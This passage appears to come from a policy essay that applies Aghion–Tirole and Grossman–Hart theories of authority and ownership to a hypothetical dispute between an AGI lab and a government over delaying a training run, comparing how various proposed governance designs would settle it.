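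The example also doesn't quite fit the model's concept of doing nothing, which would mean waiting for approval if a project needs it to train, but may mean training if a lab has already scheduled a run. In the model, either side can learn all the facts on its own, whereas in the example each side starts with half of them.

### When closer supervision helps

The government can raise E by hiring experts and demanding more reports. But a lab that expects officials to overrule it gains less from investigating, so e may fall. In the table's last row, e has dropped to 0.5 and the chance that nothing happens is 25 percent, up from 9 percent under the light supervision in the first row.

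Whether the government is still better off depends on how far its aims differ from the lab's. Suppose the government's favorite is worth 100 to it and the lab's is worth 80 on average. Light supervision is worth about 75 (10 percent of 100 plus 81 percent of 80), while close supervision, with the lab's weaker effort, is worth 70. If the lab's favorite were worth only 50, close supervision would be worth about 63 and light supervision about 51. These figures leave out the cost of supervision.

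Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct and more checking makes people behave better. Inspecting whether a lab secures its model weights should therefore help. Second-guessing its researchers about a training run is riskier, because they might put less work into forming a judgment.

It also matters when the government can step in. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who can't approve a project beforehand but can stop it later at some cost. Even if she discovers a better option, she lets the project continue unless the loss from doing so is large. An official who could only halt a training run already under way might therefore tolerate one they would have refused to approve.

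Urgency tends to help the lab. In another version of the model, the boss can start checking only after she gets a proposal, and she checks less when the opportunity will soon expire. News that China is racing ahead would probably have this effect. A lab that wanted its own way might submit its plan late, though Aghion and Tirole suggest this could make the boss suspicious.

When a lab answers to several governments, as in Forethought's consortium, each government might leave the checking to the others, and the lab might play them against each other. But governments with conflicting interests may check more carefully for themselves, and one of them is more likely to use a veto if it has one.

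Some ways of informing the government involve little second-guessing. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a warning channel modeled on CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. An AGI version that reached every recipient at once would also be harder for a lab's policy team to filter.

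### Ownership and the decisions no contract foresaw

A contract could settle a simple version of the test case in advance, for example by requiring the lab to wait if a safety score falls below some level, but it couldn't settle everything. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) sets out the earlier theory behind Hart's coal mine example. In that theory, the owner of an asset holds the residual rights over it, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves out.

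In one of their examples, a publisher wants a second print run that its contract with the printer doesn't mention. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do it.

Suppose an agency pays a lab for a training run, and the contract has clauses for failed safety tests and for theft, but none for an ambiguous test result in the same week as a theft. If that happens, whichever of the two owns the machines and the weights decides whether to wait.

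Ownership would matter much less if the contract had covered this situation, because the owner would already have signed away the decision. It matters most when there are many surprises. Situational Awareness predicts a year in which the situation changes every week and even the problems aren't clear ahead of time. If that is roughly right, a contract will fail to cover many of the decisions that come up.

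Grossman and Hart assume, however, that once the surprise arrives, both sides know the same facts and can bargain without cost. A worthwhile second print run therefore happens whoever owns the press, but the printer gets a better deal if he does. Similarly, if a three-month delay is worth $2 billion to the agency and costs the lab $1 billion, the agency can pay the lab to wait. In a real crisis, ownership would affect the decision as well as the price, because the two sides would know different things and might have only days to agree, and most of the people at risk would have no part in the bargain.

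Grossman and Hart also give a reason for the government not to own everything. An owner can't credibly promise to intervene only when it would help, because residual rights cover what nobody could list beforehand. If the government bought a lab, the lab's managers would therefore have less reason to invest effort early on, perhaps including in the better safety tests that would have made the crisis easier. Buying the lab makes sense only if the benefits of control exceed this loss.

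The theory also suggests which assets to look at. Grossman and Hart compare an insurance company's own sales agents with independent ones and find that the important difference is who owns the client list. For an AGI project, who owns the weights and the compute probably matters more than whether the researchers are contractors or civil servants. Calling a project a "public-private partnership" doesn't settle who owns them, so the blanks in the first table's columns for weights and compute are serious gaps.

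An owner's control is limited even in unforeseen situations. By Grossman and Hart's definition, an owner keeps only the rights that "the government or some other party has not taken by force". A lab facing an export ban still owns its model but can't do much with it. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* also objects that theories of this kind assume perfect enforcement of residual rights, although outsiders may be able to capture part of an asset when protecting it is costly. In the test case, China has already stolen a copy of the weights, and their legal owner has no control over that copy.

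### Where the designs agree and what changes the outcome

Almost every design relies on people from today's labs to build the model and interpret the tests, so real authority over the delay would initially rest with much the same researchers, whoever employed them. Few of the designs explain how to remove a leader who chooses badly. Most give someone a way to prevent a run, but none gives the government a practical way to make unwilling researchers start one. A lab that wants to wait three months can usually get at least part of that delay.

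The designs differ much more if the lab wants to train and the government wants to wait. The outcome then depends mostly on whether a training run needs anyone's approval. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the run can't start without a supermajority, so a disagreement delays it. Under Bostrom's model, the run is also delayed if the government uses its veto. Under Stargate, the commission's program, and the measures of 2026, the run goes ahead unless officials find a power they can use to stop it.

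The voting rule can matter as much as who votes. In Harris and Harris's project, a single official could force a delay under one rule but be outvoted under another. The number of projects also matters, because a delay in a merged project covers all the leading American labs, while a delay at a single lab may just let a competitor take the lead.

Other differences hardly affect this case. Selling the data center to a pension fund or giving the public 5 percent of the profits wouldn't change who decides. But adding a few words could reverse the result in some designs. If Forethought added large training runs to its consortium's list of major decisions, the United States could no longer start one alone. If the commission's contracts required a federal official to approve each large run beforehand, a disagreement would delay the run, even though the lab still owned everything.
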